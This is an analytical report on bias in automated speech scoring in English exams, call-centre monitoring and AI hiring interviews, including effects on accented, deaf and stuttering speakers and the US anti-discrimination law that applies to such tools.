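Matching on human ratings, as Cai and colleagues did, avoids the assumption that good writers are good speakers. But it cannot detect a prejudice that the raters share, and it can make a fair scorer look biased. Suppose university students understand a Vietnamese speaker as well as they understand other speakers marked 4, but the raters, put off by the accent, give a 3. A scorer that correctly gives a 4 will look biased in favour of Vietnamese speakers, and its developers might adjust it to match the raters' lower mark.

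This risk is realistic. Kwako and colleagues cite research in which raters were more lenient towards people who shared their first language. They also cite a review which found that people's ratings of accented speech correspond poorly to how much of it they can transcribe. Only two contractors with the same training supplied the ratings in the main part of Duolingo's training data, so any bias they shared would affect most of it.

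Having ordinary listeners transcribe the recordings would measure intelligibility more directly. The listeners should resemble the people a test taker will meet, including students who are non-native speakers. Duolingo could then use the share of words the listeners understood in place of θ.

In a study by Isbell and colleagues, summarised by Naismith and colleagues, university professors, staff and students rated how easy test takers were to understand and how ready they were for academic study. Their ratings correlated strongly with scores on the Duolingo exam, at roughly 0.74 to 0.89. The raters were the kind of people test takers would need to understand them at university, but their ratings were opinions about the speech and may include prejudice.

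### TOEFL and Pearson in 2026

ETS introduced a new version of TOEFL in January 2026. Its speaking section takes about eight minutes. Test takers repeat seven sentences and then answer four questions from a prerecorded interviewer. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026), the company scores the answers with its AI engine and uses human ratings to train and oversee it.

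Manna et al. (2025), in *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual*, add that human raters take over when the engine has low confidence or runs into difficulty, and regularly review a random sample. Manna et al. also say that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, which is hard to reconcile with the simpler account for teachers. Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, conclude that ETS has not fully specified how much people are involved. Their report comes from IELTS, a competing exam in which a human examiner conducts and scores the speaking test.

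The engine's measures of intelligibility include correct pronunciation and the "naturalness" of rhythm and stress. If "natural" means close to a native speaker's pattern, the score will partly measure how strong a speaker's accent is. An older ETS engine, SpeechRater, compared the length of test takers' vowels with that of expert speakers and gave higher marks for shorter and more even gaps between stressed syllables. Such measures may help predict how well people understand a speaker, but they can also penalise a rhythm that listeners follow easily.

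Published figures on agreement between software and human raters are high:

| Exam | Software and human raters | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Duolingo, speaking (2025) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TOEFL, speaking (new version) | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Pearson's scoring system (2019) | 0.96 | not given |

The middle column makes the software look better relative to human raters than it should, because for Duolingo and TOEFL it compares the software with an average of human ratings, while the last column compares single ratings. Averages contain less chance error, so they are easier to predict. Even with this advantage, TOEFL's engine does clearly worse than a second human rater. Manna et al. say that ETS checks the engine's fairness for subgroups, but the correlation in the table is for all test takers together.

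Less is known about Pearson's scoring system. Cai and colleagues rely on a 2019 document in which the company says its system measures "many hundreds" of features in each answer, including rhythm, emphasis and pronunciation accuracy. They found little explanation of how these features produce a pronunciation score.

Much of the criticism of these exams comes from competitors. In the ETS report *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated scoring limits how much academic language its exam can test. Less than a year later, IELTS published similar criticism of ETS by Ren and Blackhurst. They point out that TOEFL's guide has human raters reward answers that address the question, but the scoring engine's published list of features does not include relevance. They also consider repeating sentences a poor imitation of real conversation. Readers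 can easily check both criticisms against ETS's manual, so the commercial rivalry is not a reason to dismiss them.

### Test takers who stutter

Duolingo's exam and TOEFL both use timing measures that can penalise people who stutter. Duolingo's software measures words per second as part of fluency. TOEFL's software counts pauses and hesitations and measures speaking rate and the length of uninterrupted speech, even when the task is only to repeat a sentence. TOEFL's human raters would not necessarily correct the result, because ETS also asks them to reward "a good conversational speaking pace".

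Duolingo allows 50% extra time per question, hearing aids and other assistive devices, and lets people describe any other accommodation they need. Its list has nothing specific to stuttering. Extra time would let someone who stutters finish an answer, which could help their marks for content and vocabulary, but it would not change their speaking rate. A person who says 90 words in 90 seconds and 135 words in 135 seconds speaks at one word per second both times. A more useful accommodation would be to leave fluency out of the score, or to have a trained person judge it.

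Duolingo's new pronunciation scorer could also mark down people who stutter, because it compares the recording with a Whisper transcript, which may leave out repetitions. If someone says "b- b- because" and the transcript has only "because", the scorer might skip the extra sounds without harm, or it might match them to the wrong speech sounds and lower the mark. Cai and colleagues did not include people who stutter among the groups they compared, and Kwako and colleagues excluded pupils with disabilities.

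Native English speakers would be good subjects for testing both problems. A vendor could compare the speaking-section scores of native speakers who stutter with those of native speakers of similar age and education who do not. Both groups would have full command of English, so the vendor would not need to match them on human ratings or other skills. If those who stutter scored lower, the exam would be scoring their stutter as poor English.

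## Automated monitoring of call-centre workers

Supervisors in call centres used to judge workers by listening to a small sample of their calls. Software can now transcribe and score every call. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) describes one such system at the legal arm of the Co-op, a British grocery and funerals group. A whistleblower told The Guardian that the OpenAI system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call about wills, probate and estates, and gives managers pass and fail scores.

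A call-centre worker may have dozens of calls scored in a day, while a job applicant may face only a few automated interviews in an entire search. If the speech recogniser handles the worker's voice poorly, the same error can recur on every call.

### What the software scores

Many products apply a checklist to the transcript. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe a language model that answers yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and writes coaching notes for the worker. All three worked at Observe.AI, which sells this kind of software. Other measures use the timing of the call or the sound of the voice. Christl's report for the research group Cracked Labs covers products from Genesys, NICE, Cogito and CallMiner, including tools that measure emotion and mood.

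The table lists common measures and how each could misjudge a worker who is doing the job well:

| Measure | What the software looks for | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Script adherence | The share of scripted words that appear in the transcript | The recogniser gets correctly spoken words wrong |
| Required disclosures | A set statement, such as a warning that the call is recorded | One wrong word can hide the whole statement |
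| Silence | Time when nobody speaks | A worker who stutters has a block, or a deaf worker waits for captions |
| Overlap | Time when both people speak | A customer interrupts a worker who is stuck on a word |
| Tone | Pitch, loudness and speed | An accent or deaf speech has a different melody |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative feeling in the words or the voice | The customer is angry about something the worker didn't cause |

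A call's sentiment score depends partly on the customer, so it can also reflect the customer's prejudice. If callers are ruder to workers with foreign accents, those workers' calls will get more negative scores even if the transcripts are perfect.

Tone is hard to score because the right tone depends on the call. A researcher interviewed for *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, warned that software could penalise workers for not sounding cheerful when cheerfulness would be inappropriate. One example is a call about a dead relative's estate. The Co-op's legal arm, however, says its system helps to keep its service empathetic. The European Union bans most software that infers workers' emotions from their voices.

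### How scores affect pay and jobs

In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom in November 2025. Among those in telecoms and finance, 81.3% said their employer recorded their voices constantly. Pannini and Benassi say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the percentage covers only recording.

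In interviews, union representatives at eight call centres said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For a worker with a possible monthly bonus of £300, that would be £120. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Developers and managers usually told them that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many of the representatives suspected that it also responded to accent or could disadvantage neurodivergent workers. These suspicions are hard to test from inside a call centre because workers can't see the scoring criteria and many managers barely understand them.

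Employers can also use scores to decide who gets coaching, a reprimand or a promotion. GAO lists dismissal as another possible consequence of misreading monitoring data, but it gives no case of a worker who lost a job because of an accent.

The best argument for scoring every call is that small samples are unreliable. Human reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, and they can be inconsistent or biased. Suppose a worker handles 400 calls a month and normally does 90% of them properly. If a supervisor checks five, the standard error of the worker's pass rate is

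√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points, so luck largely determines the result. With all 400 calls, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

Scoring more calls reduces only random errors. If a worker's accent makes the software fail one extra call in ten, the monthly score will be ten points too low no matter how many calls it includes. It will also look more trustworthy than a score based on five calls reviewed by a supervisor, because it barely changes from month to month.

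Scoring every call can also reveal problems that recur across many calls, and the Co-op's legal arm says it allows better coaching and more consistent service. The company has received no formal complaints about the system, but one employee, speaking anonymously to The Guardian, objected to "being monitored absolutely every word that you say".

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that scores are accurate, because a worker who doesn't know the criteria can't easily spot a wrong score. Speaking publicly may also be risky. The Communications Workers of America, an American union, alleges in *Call Center Workers File Charges Over Company Retaliation* that the outsourcing company Concentrix illegally fired two workers quoted in an article on AI monitoring. That dispute concerns what they said to the press, not their scores.

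### D.K.'s script score

The clearest account of speech recognition software lowering a worker's score comes from D.K., the Deaf employee whose complaint against Intuit mainly concerns a later interview. According to the ACLU complaint, in her first year of answering TurboTax customers' calls she did well on most measures, including customer ratings, but not on the score Intuit's own software gave her for how closely she followed her scripts. After meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was failing to recognise some of her words because of her deaf accent and wrongly reporting that she had strayed from the script.

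She says she raised this with her supervisors, who told her nothing could be done to measure her more accurately. Intuit instead moved her from phone calls to text chat. Her overall scores stayed high.

The clearest effect of the low score was her move to chat, which stopped the software from scoring her speech but also took her off a task that, by her account, customers thought she did well. The score didn't cost her a bonus or stop her promotion in 2021, and the complaint says only that it "may have" influenced her rejection in 2024. Intuit rejects the whole complaint.

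If Intuit recorded the calls, someone who understood D.K.'s speech could easily have checked the score by listening to 20 of them with the script in hand. The supervisors may have meant that they couldn't change the software, but they could have replaced its score with one given by a person.

### How a pass mark magnifies errors

An invented example shows how quickly recognition errors can ruin a script score. Suppose workers must read a 40-word statement, and the software passes a call if it recognises at least 36 of the words. If it misses each word with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing is the chance of no more than four misses:

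P(pass) = Σ C(40, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4.

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k words the software misses. For workers who read every word correctly, the results are:

| Words missed | Calls passed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 19% | 10% |
| 25% | 1.6% |

At 30 calls a day, the worker in the first row fails one or two calls a day, while the worker in the last row passes about one every two days. The software recognises 95% of the first worker's words and 75% of the second's, a gap of 20 points, but with the pass mark their pass rates differ by 93 points.

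The middle rows use the average word error rates for white and Black speakers on identical phrases in the 2020 dialect audit. The comparison is rough because those rates include inserted words and the best current recognisers make fewer errors. But phone lines and headsets can make speech harder to recognise, and a stricter pass mark would produce similar results even at lower error rates.

Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because the worker reads the same words in the same accent every time. If the software always misses the same ten words, the worker in the last row never passes, and if it always misses the same two, the worker in the first row never fails. If bad phone connections instead made a quarter of a worker's calls unintelligible and left the rest perfect, the software would still miss 25% of the words overall, but the worker would pass 75% of calls.

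Lowering the pass mark helps some workers but weakens the check. With a pass mark of 26 words, a worker whose words the software misses 25% of the time would pass about 95% of calls. But a worker with a 5% miss rate could skip ten words and still pass 98% of calls. This would be a serious problem if the skipped words were a legal warning. Having a person listen to failed calls before they count would protect the first worker without letting the second skip words.

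### Evidence of bias

No known independent audit has tested whether commercial call-scoring products give workers with different accents different scores for equally good calls, including scores for tone and sentiment. The audits of speech recognition, including the one with role-played service calls, make lower scores for some accents plausible, but they measured transcript accuracy. A product may still score a checklist item correctly, such as whether the worker greeted the customer, when the transcript has many wrong words.

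GAO reports that four of the 11 organisations it interviewed said tools that monitor speech can harm workers with accents. One researcher said call-centre software may wrongly record these workers as going off script, which could get them reprimanded or dismissed. This matches D.K.'s account, but GAO attributes it only to the researcher and gives no error rates. The organisations included the ACLU and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, but no call-centre operator or maker of call-scoring software. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, had called an earlier GAO report on workplace monitoring one-sided because it relied on public comments. GAO also reviewed 122 studies for the 2025 report, and two found that some monitoring tools could misjudge Black workers' performance.

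CWA District 2-13's *CWAer Brings AI Expertise to Senate Briefing* reports that a call-centre worker with 23 years' experience told US senators that monitoring tools fail to recognise some pronunciations and styles of speech. In a statement for the same union from about 2023, Salaam reported that most of the call-centre members the union surveyed said automated feedback tools worsened their stress. Members did not say this of every AI tool, so the result is less likely to reflect a general dislike of AI. However, it concerns stress rather than accuracy, and workers could find an accurate score just as stressful.

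In the most detailed test of scoring, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI took 3,000 real call transcripts, changed details that should not matter, and had 18 language models score both versions. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Averaged across the models, changing only the worker's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped about 6% of verdicts. Adding cultural or linguistic cues as well, such as a few Spanish words, raised this to almost 10%, or about five verdicts per call on a 50-question checklist.

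A flip can raise or lower a score, so these figures don't show that any group scored lower. Some flips may also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. The models' accuracy on the checklist questions ranged from 66% to 94%, and the fairer models were not always more accurate. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

Information about a worker's past performance had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4% of verdicts. If speech recognition errors lower a worker's early scores and the employer includes those scores in the prompt for later calls, the model may judge the later calls more harshly even if their transcripts are perfect. An employer can avoid this by leaving past scores out of the prompt.

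The test used only text, so it did not measure the effects of transcription errors or tone. It covered disability by adding statements such as that the worker uses a screen reader, which is very different from scoring the speech of someone who stutters. A vendor with the recordings could fill much of this gap by comparing transcripts of calls as the interview experiment did.

For now, workers depend on managers to correct scores. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about sentiment scoring where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could change it. In some call centres, reviews were hard to get. In October 2024, the US Department of Labor published advice that employers should let workers correct data used in important decisions about them, but it had removed the advice from its website by the end of January 2025.

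### Software that changes workers' accents

Some call centres instead use software that converts a worker's accent during a call. Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, introduced such software from Sanas, a Californian start-up, for its Indian staff and planned to extend it to Africa, Latin America and the Philippines, according to *Teleperformance launches accent translation AI for Indian agents* (2025). It also invested $13 million in Sanas. heise online reported in *AI helps call center employees to speak without an accent* that Teleperformance had not said which clients' calls used the software.

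Sanas says it aims to reduce "accent-based discrimination", TechSpot reports. If customers understand a worker more easily, calls may be shorter and need fewer follow-ups. Workers may also suffer less abuse, which a Sanas founder presents as the main benefit in an interview quoted by the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Supporters add that the software could open jobs to people whom employers now reject for their accents.

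*Sanas's AI White Voice*, an academic critique, describes how call-centre workers in countries such as India and the Philippines often take accent training and adopt American names to avoid customers' hostility. Accent-changing software that workers could switch on and off might be less of a burden than months of training.

One criticism of accent-softening software is that it makes workers sound white and American. The Conversation's *Why AI software softening accents is problematic* describes a related criticism, that it erases people's identity. A former call-centre worker from Bangalore, quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*, said, "It's favouring an American or British accent above an Indian one." He doubted that anyone would do the same to a Scottish accent. The software may spare workers some abuse, but it doesn't change customers' prejudice and may reinforce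 employers' belief that the accent was the problem.

Tech Newsday's *AI accent-masking in call centres sparks scrutiny in Canada* (2026) reports that a union representative told a parliamentary committee in April that at least one of the country's three big telecoms companies used accent-masking software for workers abroad. Canadian unions also fear that the software misleads customers about whom they are talking to and speeds up the loss of Canadian jobs. The concern about jobs conflicts with the interests of the workers abroad who would get them.

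The claims about shorter calls and less abuse come mainly from companies that sell or use the software. A journalist's demonstration provides limited independent evidence of the software's quality. Chan (2022), in *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, at first couldn't tell the converted voice from those of friends in Brooklyn, but later noticed that it stressed the wrong syllable of "technology". The software may have improved in the four years since.

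Accent conversion could also change monitoring scores. If the employer's recogniser receives the converted voice, it may make fewer errors with the script, but wrongly stressed words could cause new errors. If it receives the original voice, the customer hears a standard accent while the software still marks the worker down for their original accent. An employer could measure both effects by recording and scoring both versions of the same calls. It could test the claims about abuse by switching the conversion on for a random half of calls, with the workers' consent, and comparing how customers behave.

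## United States law on hiring tests and disability

US federal law has no rules specific to speech scoring, so applicants who believe an automated interview treated them unfairly rely mainly on two older statutes. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 protects deaf people and many people who stutter or have aphasia. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, so it is the main law available to speakers of African American English and people with foreign accents. Both statutes apply to employers with at least 15 employees. D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue uses both because she is Deaf and Indigenous.

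### The disability test

The ADA lets one applicant challenge a test without statistics about a group. It bars employers from using a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, "an individual with a disability", unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. A claim over an automated interview would have four steps:

1. The applicant shows that they are qualified for the job and have a disability, meaning an impairment that substantially limits a major activity such as hearing, speaking or communicating.
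2. The applicant shows that the test screened them out because of the disability. For example, they might have passed if the software had scored an accurate transcript.
3. The employer shows that the test, as it used it, is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
4. The employer also shows that no reasonable accommodation would have let the applicant meet the standard.

Statistics are often useless for such small groups. Suppose half of all applicants pass an interview, but only two of the ten who stutter do. A pass rate that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so an employer could plausibly attribute it to bad luck. One of the eight who failed could learn more by comparing the interview recording with its transcript.

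A separate provision requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill a test "purports to measure", not the applicant's impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills". If an interview is meant to measure problem solving, any marks an applicant loses for stuttering blocks or mis-transcribed deaf speech reflect the impairment.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act in employment, said in May 2022 guidance that software that judges problem solving from speech patterns is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly. It also warned that vendors who call a product free of bias usually mean bias by race, sex or national origin, and that disability needs different checks because it varies so much between people. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but the Act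 has not changed.

The provision has an exception for tests meant to measure speaking, hearing or manual skills, so a call centre could argue that it needs to test speech. Its customers need to understand the worker, however, and a speech recogniser's errors are poor evidence of whether they can. D.K.'s customers rated her highly while Intuit's software was missing her words. An employer that calls a score "communication" would still have to show that the job requires what the software measures.

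Employers must also provide reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. In an automated interview, this could mean captions typed by a person, written answers, a live interviewer or a score based on a human transcript. Applicants usually have to ask for accommodation, which is difficult if they don't know how the scoring works. A person who stutters has no reason to ask to be exempt from a speaking-rate measure if they think a recruiter, rather than software, will assess the video.

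The ADA also generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. This protects applicants, but an employer then can't easily compare real interview scores by disability. To test the software properly, the employer would need volunteers.

### The three steps of Title VII

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could break Title VII without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones and had no significant relationship to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to prohibit it explicitly.

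A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular hiring practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and produce less unequal results, but that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) and its critics at the National Women's Law Center (2026) describe these steps in much the same way.

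In the earlier example, an employer's impact ratio for applicants with a foreign accent was 0.70. The claimant would also have to show that the interview score caused the gap. Comparing scores from human and automatic transcripts would show whether the speech recogniser contributed.

The employer could reply with evidence that scores predict job performance, such as the study of HireVue's models by Liff and colleagues. That study has no results by accent, so the claimant could question whether its findings hold for accented speakers. At the third step, a more accurate recogniser at a similar price would be a strong alternative. Having people transcribe every interview would be a weaker one because of the cost.

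Title VII also bans intentional discrimination, for example by a recruiter who hears an accent and rejects the applicant because of where they come from. A claimant alleging intentional discrimination doesn't need to show a pattern across many applicants.

### Where accent and dialect fall

Title VII doesn't mention accent, but EEOC regulations cover it by including the linguistic characteristics of a national group under national origin. Courts allow an employer to reject someone for an accent if it materially interferes with the job.

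In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Manuel Fragante, a Filipino applicant for a clerk's job at a vehicle licensing office. He had come first among 721 people in a written exam, but his interviewers said his accent would make him hard to understand. The court accepted this reason because the clerk had to answer questions from the public. The interviewers had at least listened to him, whereas an employer that relied on a poor transcript would have evidence only that software had failed to transcribe the applicant's speech accurately.

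Dialect has no category of its own either. Speakers of African American English would normally claim race discrimination, so the statistics would cover all Black applicants, including those who don't use the dialect. Suppose 30 of 100 Black applicants use it in an interview and 30% of them pass, while the other 70 pass at the same 50% rate as white applicants. The overall pass rate for Black applicants is 44%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.88 and looks acceptable, although the ratio for the dialect speakers alone is 0.60.

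People whose speech differs only by region have less protection. A white applicant with a strong Appalachian accent might get equally bad transcripts but would struggle to link them to race or national origin.

### The Uniform Guidelines of 1978

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures explain how federal agencies apply Title VII to hiring tests. The EEOC, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted them jointly. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure that harms the prospects of a racial, ethnic or sex group is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

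The four-fifths rule comes from these guidelines, but its threshold of 0.80 isn't decisive. The accent example had only 40 applicants with a foreign accent, so its gap of 15 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors, and courts often look for two or more. A large employer might pass 5,000 of 10,000 applicants in one group and 850 of 2,000 in another. Its ratio is 0.85, but the gap is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines allow agencies to act on smaller gaps like this if they are both statistically and practically significant.

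Employers can choose between three kinds of validation evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel counts the items of documentation that the guidelines call "essential" for each:

| Kind of validity | What the employer must show | Example for an interview score | Essential items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict or correlate with job performance | People with high scores later perform better | 34 |
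| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | Applicants handle a sample customer call | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | The score measures problem solving, which the job requires | 25 |

The guidelines do not cover disability. They predate the ADA and expressly exclude duties under the earlier federal law on disability discrimination. A product could therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule for every group in an audit even if nobody had tested it with a deaf person.

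The guidelines' broad racial categories can also hide problems with accents. In Amazon's study of recorded answers, Asian participants from non-English-speaking countries scored well below those from English-speaking countries, but an audit that follows the guidelines would group them together.

### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion in February. The opinion rejects the EEOC's interpretation but keeps disparate-impact liability under Title VII as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) overstates this conclusion, reporting that the opinion declared such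 liability unconstitutional.

The opinion argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears lawsuits may adjust its decisions to even out the numbers between groups. According to the opinion, that would be racial discrimination, and the government can't pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do directly. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken Title VII, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

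The case shows that employers do face this pressure. It also shows that courts could already punish an employer who gave in to it without good evidence, which weakens the argument that the whole approach has to change.

The opinion would make claims much harder to win:

| Issue | 1978 guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | The employer needs a validation study that meets detailed standards | The employer needs a rational link to a valid business purpose |
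| Cause of the gap | The employer looks for the part of the process responsible | The claimant must prove that a specific practice is responsible |
| Alternatives | The employer looks for suitable ones as part of validation | The claimant must prove that one is equally effective, including in cost |

The Office of Legal Counsel objects that validation studies are expensive, that employers may then have to defend them in court, and that the requirements are too complicated for a typical employer to understand. It also argues that requiring validation only for procedures with unequal effects can catch employers unaware, since they often can't know the effects until they have analysed their results by race and sex. The Office treats aptitude tests, knowledge tests, SAT scores and similar procedures as job-related unless a claimant shows otherwise.

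The complaint about paperwork is partly justified. A firm that hires 20 people a year can't run a meaningful study of job performance, although a vendor with hundreds of customers can. The opinion doesn't discuss AI or speech software, and the presumption that a test is job-related is much less convincing for automated speech scoring. Identical answers on a written aptitude test get the same mark, but a speech recogniser can transcribe identical answers differently depending on the speaker's accent, and the employer won't know this without testing.

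Even under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, a claim about transcription errors could succeed. Comparing transcripts could prove that the recogniser caused the gap, and a better recogniser at the same price would be an equally effective alternative. The Office accepts that refusing such an alternative can support an inference of intentional discrimination. A claimant would still need access to the recordings and the scoring model.

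The opinion could also create legal risk for vendors such as HireVue that train their models to reduce score differences between racial groups. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even neutral steps count as discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, and the government might apply that reasoning to this kind of training. Training a speech recogniser on more African American English would be easier to defend, because it corrects transcription errors without adjusting scores by race.

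Supporters present the opinion as a return to merit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a Justice Department statement that it would "allow businesses to hire based on performance". Critics answer that disparate-impact law already addresses performance. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She adds that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

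Legal history also supports the critics. A former Justice Department civil rights lawyer quoted by the law firm Reed Smith points out that the Supreme Court has long accepted disparate-impact claims. The opinion takes part of its reasoning from recent voting-rights cases, and The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that this reasoning is untested in employment cases.

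After the opinion, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the Uniform Guidelines from its federal hiring rules. According to OPM, federal hiring procedures must still be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job, which preserves part of the purpose of validation.

### What applicants can still do

The opinion directs the EEOC but doesn't bind courts, state agencies or private claimants. Title VII is unchanged, and an applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC, get a right-to-sue notice and bring a disparate-impact case in federal court.

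Applicants have lost the agency's help with disparate-impact claims. On 4 June 2026, five days before the opinion, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan to drop disparate-impact theories from its investigations and file no lawsuits based on them. This matters more for speech scoring than for a diploma requirement, which anyone can see, because an applicant rarely has the transcript, the score or other people's results. An EEOC investigation could have obtained them before a lawsuit. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, criticised the plan because of the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

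The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the guidelines and has sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule, though courts could still use similar statistics.

Lawyers and economists interviewed by Bloomberg Government advise employers to keep monitoring their results, because private claims continue and a later administration could resume enforcement. Even so, fewer new clients have asked the economists for broad audits of hiring and pay in recent years. An employer that stops testing saves money now but will have less evidence if an applicant sues.

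The opinion leaves the ADA's provisions standing. It interprets only Title VII and does not discuss disability. It sets age discrimination aside because age is not a "suspect class", a category such as race for which courts demand a strong justification before government may treat people differently. The same reasoning should protect the ADA, since the Supreme Court declined to treat intellectual disability as a suspect class in 1985. The ADA's rules on screening out and on measuring the right skill are also in its own text, so they don't depend on *Griggs*. The ADA requires employers to treat some people differently by accommodating them, which would make little sense under a rule of identical treatment.

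A 2025 executive order, quoted by the law firm Parsons Behle, sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts". The EEOC could therefore show little interest in claims that a test screens out disabled people, though applicants can still bring them.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

Employers usually choose the pass mark, but vendors build the scoring model. The leading case on whether applicants can sue the vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns software that screens written applications, not speech. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

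In July 2024, the federal court in northern California ruled that Workday, a software vendor, could be liable under federal law as an agent of the employers that used its software. The plaintiff, Mobley, had alleged that these employers delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to the software, which recommended some people and turned others away. Epstein Becker Green notes that the court distinguished this from software that simply applies an employer's criteria.

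On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further, holding that California's anti-discrimination law can make a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The law can also cover applicants in other states if the vendor screens them from California. Lin let one plaintiff's disability claim against Workday continue.

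These rulings decide only that the claims can proceed if the allegations are true. On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of a much larger class of applicants, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to the Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request in November. It argued that it "made none of the decisions", that different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer turns on and configures them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

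Vendors of automated interviews could make the same argument, since HireVue's customers set their own pass marks. The argument would be weaker where the vendor's model produces the rating. A company that supplies only the transcript is less involved in the hiring decision, and neither ruling covers that situation.

### State and city rules

Few state or local laws require a deployer to test anything, though such laws could fill the gap left by federal enforcement. None of the rules in the table requires a deployer to check a speech recogniser's accuracy or compare scores by disability.

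| Place | Does the deployer have to test? | Groups covered by any required data |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes, through an independent audit every year | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| California, civil rights regulations | No, but testing or its absence counts as evidence | None required |
| Illinois | No, but some employers must report who gets through | Race and ethnicity |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | None required |

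New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An auditor computes impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the employer publishes a summary. The audit does not cover disability, age, accent or first language. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

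When a tool gives scores, the city's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss the harm done by a stricter pass mark. In the earlier invented example, transcription errors lower one group's average score by 0.33 standard deviations. If that group is small, about 37% of its members score above the median, compared with 50% of the others, for a ratio of 0.74. If the employer passes only the top 5%, the ratio falls to 0.48.

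Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, cover software that analyses voice or word choice in online interviews. Under these regulations, analysing tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability, and an employer may need to provide an accommodation. Separate state rules ban discrimination based on accent unless the employer proves that the accent materially interferes with the job.

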